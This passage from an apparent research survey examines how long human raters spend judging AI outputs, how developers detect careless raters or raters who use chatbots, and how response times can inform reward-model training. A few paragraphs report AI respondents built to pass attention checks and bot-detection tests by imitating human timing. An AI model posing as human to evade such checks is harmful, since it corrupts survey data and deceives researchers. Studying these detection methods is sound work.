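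*EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) compared language models adapted to Estonian. Seventy-four computer science students each received 24 pairs of conversations in exchange for course credit. Each conversation contained two prompts and two responses. The students chose the better conversation in each pair for fluency, grammar and following instructions, for usefulness or correctness, and overall. The median student took 2 hours and 24 minutes, or six minutes per pair.

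### Times worked out from budgets

When researchers state both a price per judgment and the hourly wage it should amount to, the expected time follows:

time per judgment = price per judgment / hourly wage.

*Nano* (2022), which describes a way to steer a language model with human feedback, gives a price of $0.02 per label and an estimated wage of $9.60 an hour. That works out to 7.5 seconds per label. The total payment of $79.98 covered 3,999 labels, or a little over eight hours of work. In that time, the raters in the web-search project would have made about 50 comparisons.

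A job post in *RankGen* (2022) asked freelancers to read a passage and choose which of two fragments continued it. It budgeted $100, or four hours at $25 an hour, for "two sets of 200 fragments". That allows 36 seconds per choice if the sets contain 400 choices in total, or 72 seconds if they contain 400 fragments shown in pairs. The researchers based the budget on average times in data they had already collected from earlier raters.

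*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early demonstration of RLHF on summaries, allows only a rough estimate of the time per judgment. Raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. The training data took "thousands of labeler hours" and contained about 64,000 comparisons. If the total was 2,000 hours, each comparison took 1.9 minutes on average, and if it was 5,000, each took 4.7. These hours probably include another task, since raters wrote down how they understood each summary before they saw the post. The researchers paid raters by the hour but kept only those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement.

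An hourly wage alone is not enough to calculate the time raters spent on each judgment. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an estimated hourly wage of $7.02 to $9.09 for raters who worked eight-hour days, but these figures are consistent with either 50 or 500 judgments a day.

| Work | What raters judged | Time per judgment | Basis of the figure | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nano* | One generated text | 7.5 s | Price and estimated wage | Per label |
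| *RankGen* | Two continuations of a passage | 36 or 72 s | Budget based on earlier average times | $100 for the whole job |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Feedback on a short story | 82 s | Recorded median | Above local minimum wage |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Two summaries of a book passage | 1.8 min | Recorded times, with reading shared among three comparisons | Hourly |
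| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two summaries of a Reddit post | About 2 min or more | Total hours divided by comparisons | Hourly |
| Dorkin and colleagues | Two conversations of two turns each | 6 min | Median for 24 pairs, divided by 24 | Course credit |
| Nakano and colleagues | Two answers with references | 10 min | Reported average | Hourly |

The slower judgments in the table mostly come from raters paid by the hour, and the fastest from raters paid per label. This fits the incentives, but the tasks differ too much for the table to show that pay caused the difference in speed. Checking an answer against its references would take longer than labeling a short text under either kind of pay.

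### Was there time to read everything?

For five of these projects, it is possible to estimate how long one complete reading would take at the typical speed of 238 words a minute:

| Work | Text to read | One full reading | Judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RankGen* | 340–450 words | 86–113 s | 36 or 72 s |
| Rashkin and colleagues | About 110 words | 28 s | 82 s |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Up to about 460 words | Up to 1.9 min | About 2 min or more |
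| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, three comparisons | A passage and up to 290 words of summaries | Up to 3.7 min | 5.4 min |
| Nakano and colleagues, answers only | About 260 words | 65 s | 10 min |

Some of these lengths are approximate. Where a paper gives only a limit in tokens, the table counts three words for every four tokens. The figure for story feedback is the combined length of a 31-word sample story, the undamaged version of that story, and feedback of average length. The figure for web answers is twice the length of one sample answer.

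Only the *RankGen* raters clearly had too little time to read everything at an ordinary speed. With 36 seconds per choice, they would have had to read 570 to 750 words a minute. With 72 seconds, they would have had to read 280 to 375, which a fast reader can manage, but with no time left to think. But they may not have needed to read everything, because a rater can immediately reject a fragment that switches to an unrelated subject in its first sentence. Skipping the rest is riskier when both fragments start well and one later contradicts the passage.

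The time per label in *Nano* is enough to read about 30 words. A rater could read a sentence or two and judge the tone or topic, but could not read a long paragraph.

For the Estonian conversations, six minutes is enough to read about 1,430 words of English. Raters could read everything once if the four responses averaged no more than about 350 words, or somewhat less with the prompts included. Estonian often uses one word where English uses several, so the limit in Estonian words would probably be lower.

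Raters of web answers had nearly nine minutes left after reading both answers once. In that time, they could read about 2,100 words of references if they did nothing else. But the full procedure also required them to mark claims and fill in ratings, so they may still have had too little time when answers had many long references.

A median can also hide items that took far more reading than usual. In the study of story feedback, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote about 1,300 characters on average when asked for a bulleted list without being shown examples. Reading those roughly 215 words and the story would take about 70 seconds. A rater who spent the median time on such an item would have had 12 seconds left to write feedback and answer the questions. Raters probably spent longer on these items, but they may also have skimmed them.

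Unlike the researchers who ran debates with time limits, none of these teams meant to keep raters from reading the whole text, so a shortage of time would be a flaw in their data.

### How recorded times can mislead

Mechanical Turk's standard log measures the time between accepting a task and submitting it. Workers often accept several tasks at once, so that nobody else takes them, then do them one at a time. If a worker accepts ten tasks together and spends one minute on each, the log shows one minute for the first task, two for the second and ten for the last, for an average of 5.5 minutes. At $0.25 per task, the worker earns $15 an hour, but the rate calculated from the log is $2.73. A developer who relies on the log would conclude that the worker was careful and badly underpaid.

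A script on the task page can avoid this by starting the clock when the item appears on the screen. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) paid Mechanical Turk workers per task, used a timing script to estimate their hourly wages, and paid bonuses by hand where those wages fell below $15. A script that only measures how long a page stays open still counts time when the worker is in another browser tab or away from the computer. To get closer to active time, it would also have to record whether the page is visible and whether the worker is scrolling or typing. Even then, it could miss time spent reading without scrolling or typing.

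Breaks affect averages far more than medians. If a rater spends one minute on each of 20 items but leaves one of them open during an hour's lunch, the average rises to four minutes while the median stays at one. The ten-minute average for web answers may include long pauses like this. It also combines two versions of the task. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons and could skip everything except the final verdict in the rest. If the complete version took 20 minutes and the rest averaged just under nine, the overall average would be ten minutes, even though few comparisons could have taken close to that long.

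The six minutes per pair in the Estonian study is the median student's total time divided by 24, so it is also not a true median for a single pair. If a few difficult pairs or a break took up much of the session, most pairs took less than six minutes.

Time per judgment also depends on the unit used. For book passages, the same kind of work could be reported as 1.5 minutes for the comparison alone, 4 minutes with reading included, or 1.8 minutes when three comparisons share the reading. Rankings raise a similar problem. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, raters ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers used every pair in a ranking to train the reward model. Four outputs make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so if a rater spends two minutes on each output, the time per pair is 80 seconds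 with four outputs and 30 seconds with nine, even though the rater is equally careful in both cases.

Training can take up a large part of a session. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) set fixed payments from the median time in a pilot, at $15 an hour. One experiment taught participants to apply a particular theory of what makes one option better than another and paid $7.50, which implies half an hour. Another experiment left out this lesson and paid $3.75, because participants without it took about half as long. Including the training time when dividing the longer session by the number of judgments would roughly double the apparent time per judgment.

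The average time per judgment also depends on which raters do most of the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a group of about 30 selected workers who regularly received high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk and half from the freelancing site Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week. According to the paper, they tended to take on more work, and being paid per task encouraged quicker conversations. As a hypothetical example, if one half of a group took one minute per comparison and the other half took three, the average across workers would be two minutes. If the faster half made 80% of the comparisons, the average across comparisons would be 1.4 minutes. A reward model learns from the comparisons, so the second average describes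 its training data better. In the web-search project, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so the speed of a few people could have shaped its average too.

### Does a longer time mean a better judgment?

Even an accurate time measurement doesn't show what a rater paid attention to. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text, cites research by Clark and others in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge a text by its form rather than its content. A rater can often judge fluency from a few sentences but may need to read the whole text to notice a contradiction. The survey also cites Karpinska and others, who in 2021 needed experts such as English teachers to distinguish human writing from a model's. The *RankGen* researchers avoided hiring Mechanical Turk workers because of the poor quality of ratings in that study.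 If the workers lacked the teachers' skill, spending longer on each text might not have made their judgments as good as the teachers'.

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, found that slower judgments can go with lower agreement. Six trained raters, paid by the day, first chose the best of five summaries on a familiar screen. They then switched to a new screen, where they could highlight words and ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked. They took longer with the new screen, but average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, probably because the task was harder and the screen unfamiliar. Agreement recovered to 0.52 on the last 100 items with the new screen.

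All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it and another highlighted 509 words. Recording what raters do on the page can therefore reveal differences that their opinions and times would not show. The published times are hard to use elsewhere because Gooding and colleagues divided them by text length and showed only their distribution. Readers can see which screen was slower, but not how many minutes a judgment took.

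Agreement was about the same for two tasks with very different judging times. Pairs of raters agreed 72% of the time on comparisons of Reddit summaries, which took perhaps two to five minutes each, and 73% of the time on comparisons of web answers, which took ten. The extra minutes may still have helped, because comparing two answers with references is harder and agreement might have been much lower if raters had hurried. Ties may also have been counted differently in the two figures.

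### Common practice and missing figures

Raters in research projects seem fairly often to spend one to two minutes judging a short text, which is usually enough to read it once in full and decide. They spent six to ten minutes on longer conversations and answers with references. These times don't suggest that raters generally click through without reading, although the shortest leave little room for care. The figures also come from small or unusually well-documented projects. Nakano and colleagues note that their long comparisons went against the conventional wisdom that labeling tasks should be quick and repeatable, so other developers may have allowed much less time.

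The times for training data date from 2020 to 2022, when outputs were often short. Summaries of Reddit posts, for example, had to be under 48 tokens. The newer figures come from evaluations of very short stories and Estonian conversations, and neither shows how long raters spend on training data for today's leading models. They are even less useful for estimating the time needed to grade a long report or a software project, which can be hours.

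Without published times, nobody can tell whether a developer's raters had enough time to read what they approved. Average times and lengths would only partly answer this, because they can hide long outputs that raters didn't have time to finish. Suppose judgments average two minutes, enough to read 476 words, and outputs average 400 words. If half the outputs have 100 words and half have 700, and raters spend two minutes on each, they have time to read only about two-thirds of each long one. Researchers would need to publish the length and active judging time of each item to reveal this, and they would also need gold labels for some of the long outputs to find out whether the unread text led to wrong verdicts.

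## Detecting raters who make little effort

A few careless raters can supply a large share of a dataset. Suppose one rater in ten guesses, taking ten seconds per item while the others take ninety. Each guesser completes nine items for every one a careful rater completes, so if raters can take as many items as they like, half of the verdicts will be guesses.

To find raters who make little effort, developers look at how fast each rater answers, how accurately she answers gold items (items with known answers), and what she does on the page.

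### Answers that come too fast

Students taking a test that doesn't affect their grades often rush through some of the questions by guessing. In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed using response times to identify these rapid guesses. Researchers set a time threshold for each question, too short for anyone to have read the question and worked out the answer. A student's effort score is the share of questions on which she took longer than the threshold.

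It also matters when the fast answers occur. In an exam with consequences, students who guess rapidly are often running out of time. In a test without consequences, rapid guesses tend to be scattered throughout and suggest that students have lost interest. Similarly, a rater whose fast answers all come just before a batch expires may simply be short of time.

Researchers can set a time threshold by looking at how long everyone took. If the times cluster around four seconds and again around forty, the threshold goes between the two clusters. Another common rule sets it at 10% of the question's average time. Researchers can check the threshold against accuracy. On a four-option question, answers faster than the threshold should be right about 25% of the time, as random answers would be.

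These methods need many answers to the same question, but often only a few raters judge each AI output. A developer could instead estimate reading time from the text's length. At 238 words a minute, reading 100 words takes 25 seconds and reading 2,000 takes more than eight minutes, so the 10% rule gives thresholds of 2.5 and 50 seconds.

A single cut-off of 20 seconds would work badly for both outputs. It would pass a rater who spent 25 seconds on the 2,000-word output, although she could have read only about 100 words of it. It would also flag a rater who noticed after 12 seconds that the 100-word output answered the wrong question. In the earlier diffusion-model example, the strong rater was both faster and more accurate than the weak one, so a cut-off would tend to remove the better rater first. A rater may also answer quickly because she strongly prefers one response.

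Careless people may be only slightly faster than careful ones. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, gave 213 people at New York University a short questionnaire containing an instruction that only careful readers would notice. Those who missed it finished in 153 seconds on average, and those who followed it in 191. In later studies, people took about 25 seconds over the instruction, so the two groups may have differed by only about 13 seconds on the rest of the questionnaire.

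Even a well-chosen threshold catches only people who read almost nothing. A rater who reads the first quarter of a 2,000-word output takes about two minutes and passes easily. Raters who know about a minimum time can also wait it out, as some Mechanical Turk workers say they do.

### Attention checks

The instruction in that questionnaire was an attention check. The question looked like it was about which sports people take part in, but its text included an instruction to ignore the list and click on the title. Of the 213 participants, 46% failed. In an earlier version on paper, 29% of students with no plans to study psychology failed, compared with 14% of similar students who had a supervisor in the room.

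Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether people who failed the check had also been careless elsewhere. Before the check, participants imagined being on a hot beach and stated the most they would pay for a cold soda. Some read that it came from a fancy resort and others from a run-down grocery store, a difference of a few words that normally changes people's answers. Those who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, but their answers varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. A direct test of whether those who passed and those who failed responded differently was not statistically significant either (p = 0.125), so the evidence is weaker than these averages suggest.

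In a second study, 144 people saw the check first and had to repeat it until they passed. The 50 who failed on the first attempt went on to offer $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. They could do the task but had not been reading. A developer who removes a rater after one failed check may lose someone who would have worked well after a reminder. Asking raters how hard they tried is unlikely to identify the ones who make little effort. In the first study, people who failed the check rated their motivation at 5.5 out of 9, and people who passed rated theirs at 5.6.

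A rater who recognizes this kind of check can watch for it and skim everything else. Gold items that look like the rest of the work are harder to spot, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment on safety judgments, these items separated good raters from poor ones better than explicit instructions did.

### How quickly gold items expose a guesser

In the 90-second debate study, Parrish and colleagues barred judges who scored below 60% after at least five gold items. A judge who guesses between two options has a 50% chance of getting at least three of the first five right, which is enough to avoid being barred at that point. A judge who is right 89% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting fewer than three.

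The researchers kept checking after the fifth gold item. Repeated checks catch more guessers but also give careful judges more chances to fail. With one gold item in ten, the share of judges who would still have access is:

| Gold items seen | Items completed | Guessers (50% right) | Judges who are 70% right | Judges who are 89% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 19% | 62% | 97% |
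| 20 | 200 | 8% | 54% | 96% |

A single check after 20 gold items would let 25% of guessers through, compared with 8% under repeated checks. But even with repeated checks, every guesser completes about 50 items before the first check. If each item took 20 minutes to judge properly, 50 items would be nearly 17 hours of paid work.

Parrish and colleagues made the gold items easy on purpose. For judges who saw arguments, they paired the wrong answer with an argument from a different question, a mismatch that anyone who read the argument should have noticed. The median judge got 89% of the gold items right, whereas accuracy on ordinary items was around 70%. If the gold items had been as hard as the ordinary ones, the rule would have removed nearly half of these judges by the twentieth gold item, however hard they tried.

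Easy gold items catch a judge who reads nothing, but a judge who reads the arguments without opening the story will still pass.

About 12 of the 194 judges lost access. If all 194 had been 89% accurate and had each seen 20 gold items, the rule would have removed about seven of them by chance. Some of the 12 may therefore have been careful.

The number of gold items also matters because workers notice repeats. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite research in which workers flagged gold items that came from a small pool. They also describe a rule of thumb, developed for tasks such as guessing prices, that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so 10 for 100 labels and 100 for 10,000. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items because raters can game a smaller set more easily.

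### What raters do on the page

Records of how people work may reveal carelessness even where no gold label exists. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) describes a script that records clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses. In one example, two workers each add two tags to an image. The careless worker types both tags in a row and submits, while the careful one looks at the image, types a tag, scrolls back to look again and then types the second.

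The researchers tested the method on three Mechanical Turk tasks: picking out nouns, tagging images and answering questions about a passage. They used the logs to train models that predict whether a worker's results are good enough. The logs alone were enough for useful predictions, and the models also worked on related tasks.

The noun task shows why accuracy can be a poor measure of effort. Workers classified 83% of the words correctly, but leaving the form blank would have scored 73%, and ticking only half of the nouns would have scored 86%. The 185 completed lists came from only 21 people, so a model trained to detect carelessness could instead learn to recognize individual workers' habits. To rule this out, researchers need to test the model on workers whose lists were not in its training data.

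Judging whether a document is relevant to a search topic is closer to rating AI outputs. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues used workers' behavior during this task to predict whether a label is correct and how accurate the worker is (*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, 2018). A developer with a fixed budget could use such predictions to buy extra judgments only where the first ones look doubtful.

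Studies of AI outputs have also recorded behavior, such as tab switching (Zhu and colleagues) and highlighting (Gooding and colleagues). For long outputs, it may be enough to record whether the rater scrolled to the end and opened the cited sources. A rater who never displayed the last third of a report can't have read that part, however long the page stayed open, though displaying it doesn't prove that the rater read it.

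Raters can learn to imitate careful work. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's software merges a long stretch of scrolling into one event, so a worker can't look busy just by scrolling. It also records pauses, but it can't distinguish a pause for reading from a pause for checking a phone. A rater paid per item gains little by faking careful work if a convincing imitation takes as long as reading, unless she can do something else in the meantime.

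Logging can also harm honest raters. Some browsers block or garble the data, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur had to exclude 15 of 200 noun lists because no log arrived. A developer who treated a missing log as a sign of cheating would penalize workers for their software. A logging script can also send sensitive information without the rater's knowledge. The researchers let workers choose whether to upload their logs, but in a paid project, careless raters could decline.

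### Raters who let an AI do the work

All of these methods may miss a rater who uses a chatbot to answer, because they rely on low-effort raters working too fast, missing instructions or giving poor answers.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each medical abstract they summarized. They trained a classifier to recognize AI-written summaries and estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from language models, depending on the classification threshold. Keystroke logs supported the classifier's labels. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written.

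*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to discourage AI use in a follow-up with 720 workers on Prolific. Asking workers not to use AI and showing the abstract they were summarizing as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Blocking copy and paste instead of using an image worked about equally well, but it meant that copying could no longer serve as a clue to AI use. In a separate sample of 168 workers, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not.

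Copying is still not proof of AI use, since the classifier labeled almost half of the copiers' summaries as human. Copying is also common. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Asking workers afterwards is no more reliable. In the follow-up study, there was strong evidence that 31 workers had used AI, such as leftover text from ChatGPT's website, but only 11 of them admitted it.

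These were writing tasks. A rater who only has to choose A or B leaves no text for a classifier to examine. If she lets a chatbot choose for her, she may also do well on gold items. Liu and colleagues use the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain as gold items, and in most of the six datasets they tested, the model agreed with human raters on more than 90% of the most certain tenth. Comparisons this easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too. The developer would be paying for human judgment but getting the chatbot's, which might have the same blind spots as the model under evaluation.

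AI can also replace the person entirely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks while imitating human timing and behavior on the page. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its members over time. Of the reply's five writers, one works for Prolific, which is such a platform, and another used to advise it.

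In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. The five best tests checked for signs such as unnatural typing patterns and whether the respondent followed instructions that only a machine could see. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, while commercial agents working alone always failed at least one. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the firm CloudResearch. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

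Some respondents who failed may have pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who consult an AI and then answer themselves, which seems the more likely problem among raters.

When AI agents are rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag many honest people. If 5% of raters were agents and the tests caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 2.4% would mean that nearly a third of the flagged raters were human. Other tests had much higher false-alarm rates, with more than 16% of the people tested in person failing them.

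One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that evaded detection, but the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that such agents are common on survey platforms. The cost is less of a deterrent when rating work pays well. Wen and colleagues' raters, for example, earned at least $30 an hour, or more than $11 in 22.5 minutes. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

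Veselovsky and colleagues point out that using AI isn't always cheating. In their follow-up study, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the others. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a model judged stories more accurately than people working alone. A developer could allow AI tools and ask raters to report when they use them. But that would be a poor choice for a project meant to find errors that AI models miss, because raters might repeat the models' mistakes.

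### Careless raters and wrong verdicts

Accuracy is not a reliable measure of a rater's effort. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is usually right if most of the answers are correct. Wen and colleagues' raters used all their time on the reading task and still made many errors.

A developer should discard a careless rater's verdicts even if most are correct. The rater would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily, so her approval is not evidence that any particular answer is right. When careful raters make errors, the developer should give them more time, better training or access to a more reliable source. Replacing them would not help if the new raters were persuaded by the same arguments.

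A wrong answer on an easy gold item suggests that the rater wasn't reading, but on a hard one it may mean only that the item was hard or that the gold label is wrong. If several careful raters give the same "wrong" answer, the developer should check the label before removing anyone.

A suspiciously fast verdict is a good enough reason to have a second person judge the item, which costs the developer one more payment. It is a weaker reason to refuse to pay the first rater, because she may simply have been quick, and a rejection would deny her the payment and can damage her reputation.

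## Using response times to learn how strongly raters prefer an answer

A fast verdict may come from a careless rater or from one who found the choice easy. In the second case, the response time gives information about how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer. The verdict records only which answer won, so a rater who slightly prefers answer A and one who finds answer B useless both submit the same label.

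Knowing how strongly raters prefer one answer to another would help train a reward model. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if raters strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared B and C directly. A developer could estimate the strength of a preference from the share of raters who choose each answer, but most pairs in a large training set are compared only once.

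### The ratio of choice to time

The drift diffusion model also applies to preferences. The drift v is the difference in value between the two answers, positive if the rater prefers A and negative if she prefers B. She chooses A when the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold +a, and B when it reaches −a. With the noise s set to 1, she chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2va)). This is the usual reward-model formula, with 2va as the difference between the two answers' scores.

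If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

mean choice = 2P(A) − 1 = tanh(va)

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va).

Dividing the first by the second leaves

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a.

The ratio is the strength of the preference relative to the threshold. If the threshold is the same for every pair, the ratio ranks preferences correctly by strength. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) adds that, at a fixed drift and threshold, decision times have the same distribution whichever answer the rater picks. The time therefore depends on the strength of her preference but not its direction, which can be learned only from her choice.

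With a = 1, a weak preference and two strong ones look like this:

| Drift v | Raters who choose A | Mean choice | Mean decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.995 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 6 |

If 100 raters judge the pair with a drift of 3, there is a 78% chance that they all choose A. With a drift of 6, they would almost certainly all choose A, so their choices would be little help in telling the two preferences apart. But their average decision time would be twice as long for the weaker preference, and the standard error of each average is 0.02 or less.

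Response times help much less when raters are divided. If the model holds exactly and the developer knows the threshold, estimating a drift of 0.5 to a given precision takes about 18% more comparisons with choices alone than with choices and response times. For a drift of 3, it takes about 34 times as many.

### Finding a person's favorite option

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio in a bandit problem, in which an algorithm decides what to ask next based on earlier answers. The algorithm shows a person pairs of options and tries to find the person's favorite within a fixed time. It repeatedly estimates how much the person values each option and drops the least valued ones.

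The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product, though a customer may skip one instantly and hesitate over another. For each pair of options, the algorithm divides the average choice by the average decision time. It then fits a linear regression to these ratios to learn how much the person values each feature.

An algorithm that doesn't use response times could ask mostly about close pairs, where choices are more informative. But the close pairs aren't known in advance, and people take longer to answer them, which uses up the time budget.

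To test the method, Li and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated how each participant would answer the algorithm's questions and how long they would take. In all three datasets, using times as well as choices made the algorithm less likely to settle on the wrong favorite. These simulations assume that people follow the diffusion model, so they can't test whether it describes raters well.

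### Training a reward model

The ratio needs averages, but a reward model usually learns from one choice and one time per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, first consider a simple solution. A separate model predicts the mean decision time t for each pair, and training chooses the reward difference r that minimizes the average of

(Y − r × t)²,

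where Y is the choice, coded +1 or −1, and a = 1. Any error in the predicted time carries over to r. If the true difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20% too short, the estimate is 2.5.

Their improved loss also uses the recorded time T and a rough estimate r₀ from a reward model trained on choices alone:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

The added term largely corrects for a wrong time prediction. In the same example, a rough estimate of 1.8 leads to a final estimate of 2.05. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in the two predictions, so it is small if both are fairly good.

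For linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the reward differences, but grows only polynomially when response times are also used. This happens because choices become nearly unanimous when rewards are far apart.

All the response times in their experiments were simulated. One experiment used images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples for comparing AI-generated pictures. An existing scoring model was used in place of human preferences, and a diffusion process generated both the choices and the times. The improved loss estimated the scores more accurately than a method using choices alone. In another simulation, with an unknown threshold, it cut the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest threshold and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. But the simple loss did about as well as the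 improved one when the task was only to pick the better option.

### When raters want different things

These methods assume that one set of preferences explains everyone's choices. Suppose instead that 80% of raters slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 20% strongly prefer B (v = −3). The average drift is −0.2, so B has the higher average value, but A wins 59% of the comparisons. The simple ratio also favors A, because dividing the average choice by a positive time doesn't change its sign.

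Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice by its response time, so that fast choices count more. They prove that, with enough data, the weighted average approaches the true average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

They tested the method on real response times from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimate's similarity to the participants' average preference was about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. This is a small gain, on a task that involved comparing two numbers and very little reading.

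*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same diffusion model to argue that a reward model can adapt to a new type of rater from choices and response times together, but not always from choices alone.

Both arguments assume that all raters have the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people. A naturally hasty rater would then seem to have strong preferences and have too much influence on the average.

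### Comparing times only within groups

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions. It compares response times only within groups, such as verdicts by the same rater on texts of similar length, because a 30-second verdict is slow for a rater who usually takes 20 seconds but fast for one who usually takes 60. Within each group, it uses only the order of the times, not their exact values.

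Within each group, training favors a reward model that predicts larger differences for faster verdicts. Suppose a group contains two comparisons, and the reward model predicts that the winner leads by s₁ in the faster one and s₂ in the slower one. The method calculates

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

and adjusts the reward model to make this probability as large as possible. Leads of 2 for the faster verdict and 1 for the slower give 0.49, and the reverse gives 0.22. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary reward-model training.

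With simulated times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% of the comparisons. On data from a simulated diffusion process, it needed the grouping to beat training on choices alone. Accuracy was 77.7% with groups, 76.3% with choices alone, and 69.9% when the method ranked all the times together despite large differences in speed.

Real times did not help. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared language-model answers, with four verdicts on each pair. They then scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate test:

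| Measure of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Real response times | 47.2 |
| Rater's own statement ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Ranking verdicts by response time did no better than ranking them at random. The three-point gain came from agreement, which requires four judgments per pair instead of one.

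One likely reason is that the recorded times cover much more than the choice, since workers also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and gave justifications. For a typical worker, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among raters. The diffusion model predicts a negative correlation, but this one is very weak. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that some consistently fast workers may have given poor labels, which the method would have treated as strong preferences.

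### Certain or careless?

A very fast answer counts as a probable guess under minimum-time rules but as a sign of strong preference under these methods. Discarding all the fastest answers may remove the clearest preferences, while treating them all as strong preferences may give careless raters the most influence.

Random guesses do surprisingly little harm to the simple ratio. Suppose 90% of raters have a drift of 3 and the other 10% guess after 0.05 time units. The guesses lower the average choice and the average time by similar proportions, so the ratio is still 2.95. An estimate from choices alone would fall to 1.45. (ResponseRank is more exposed, because it would rank a quick guess as one of the rater's strongest preferences.)

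The ratio is less accurate when careless raters follow a shortcut. If the true drift is 0.5 and 10% of raters immediately choose the longer answer, the estimate rises to 0.62 when A is longer and falls to 0.38 when B is longer. A reward model trained on this data could learn that people strongly prefer long answers.

It is hard to judge a single fast rater. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026), raters compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each on six qualities. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Finishing both stories in 108 seconds would mean reading about 560 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. The researchers kept one very fast rater because the rater was a professional reader with an English degree, worked at a steady pace, and did not distort the overall results. These are reasonable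 grounds for keeping the data, but someone who consistently skimmed the stories could also have a steady pace and typical ratings.

Records of how long raters spend reading can help show how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared answers from a language model, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred except where the participant pointed the mouse, so the mouse's position showed roughly what each person read and for how long. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. This fits the idea that close choices take longer, though confusing text could cause both slow reading and disagreement.

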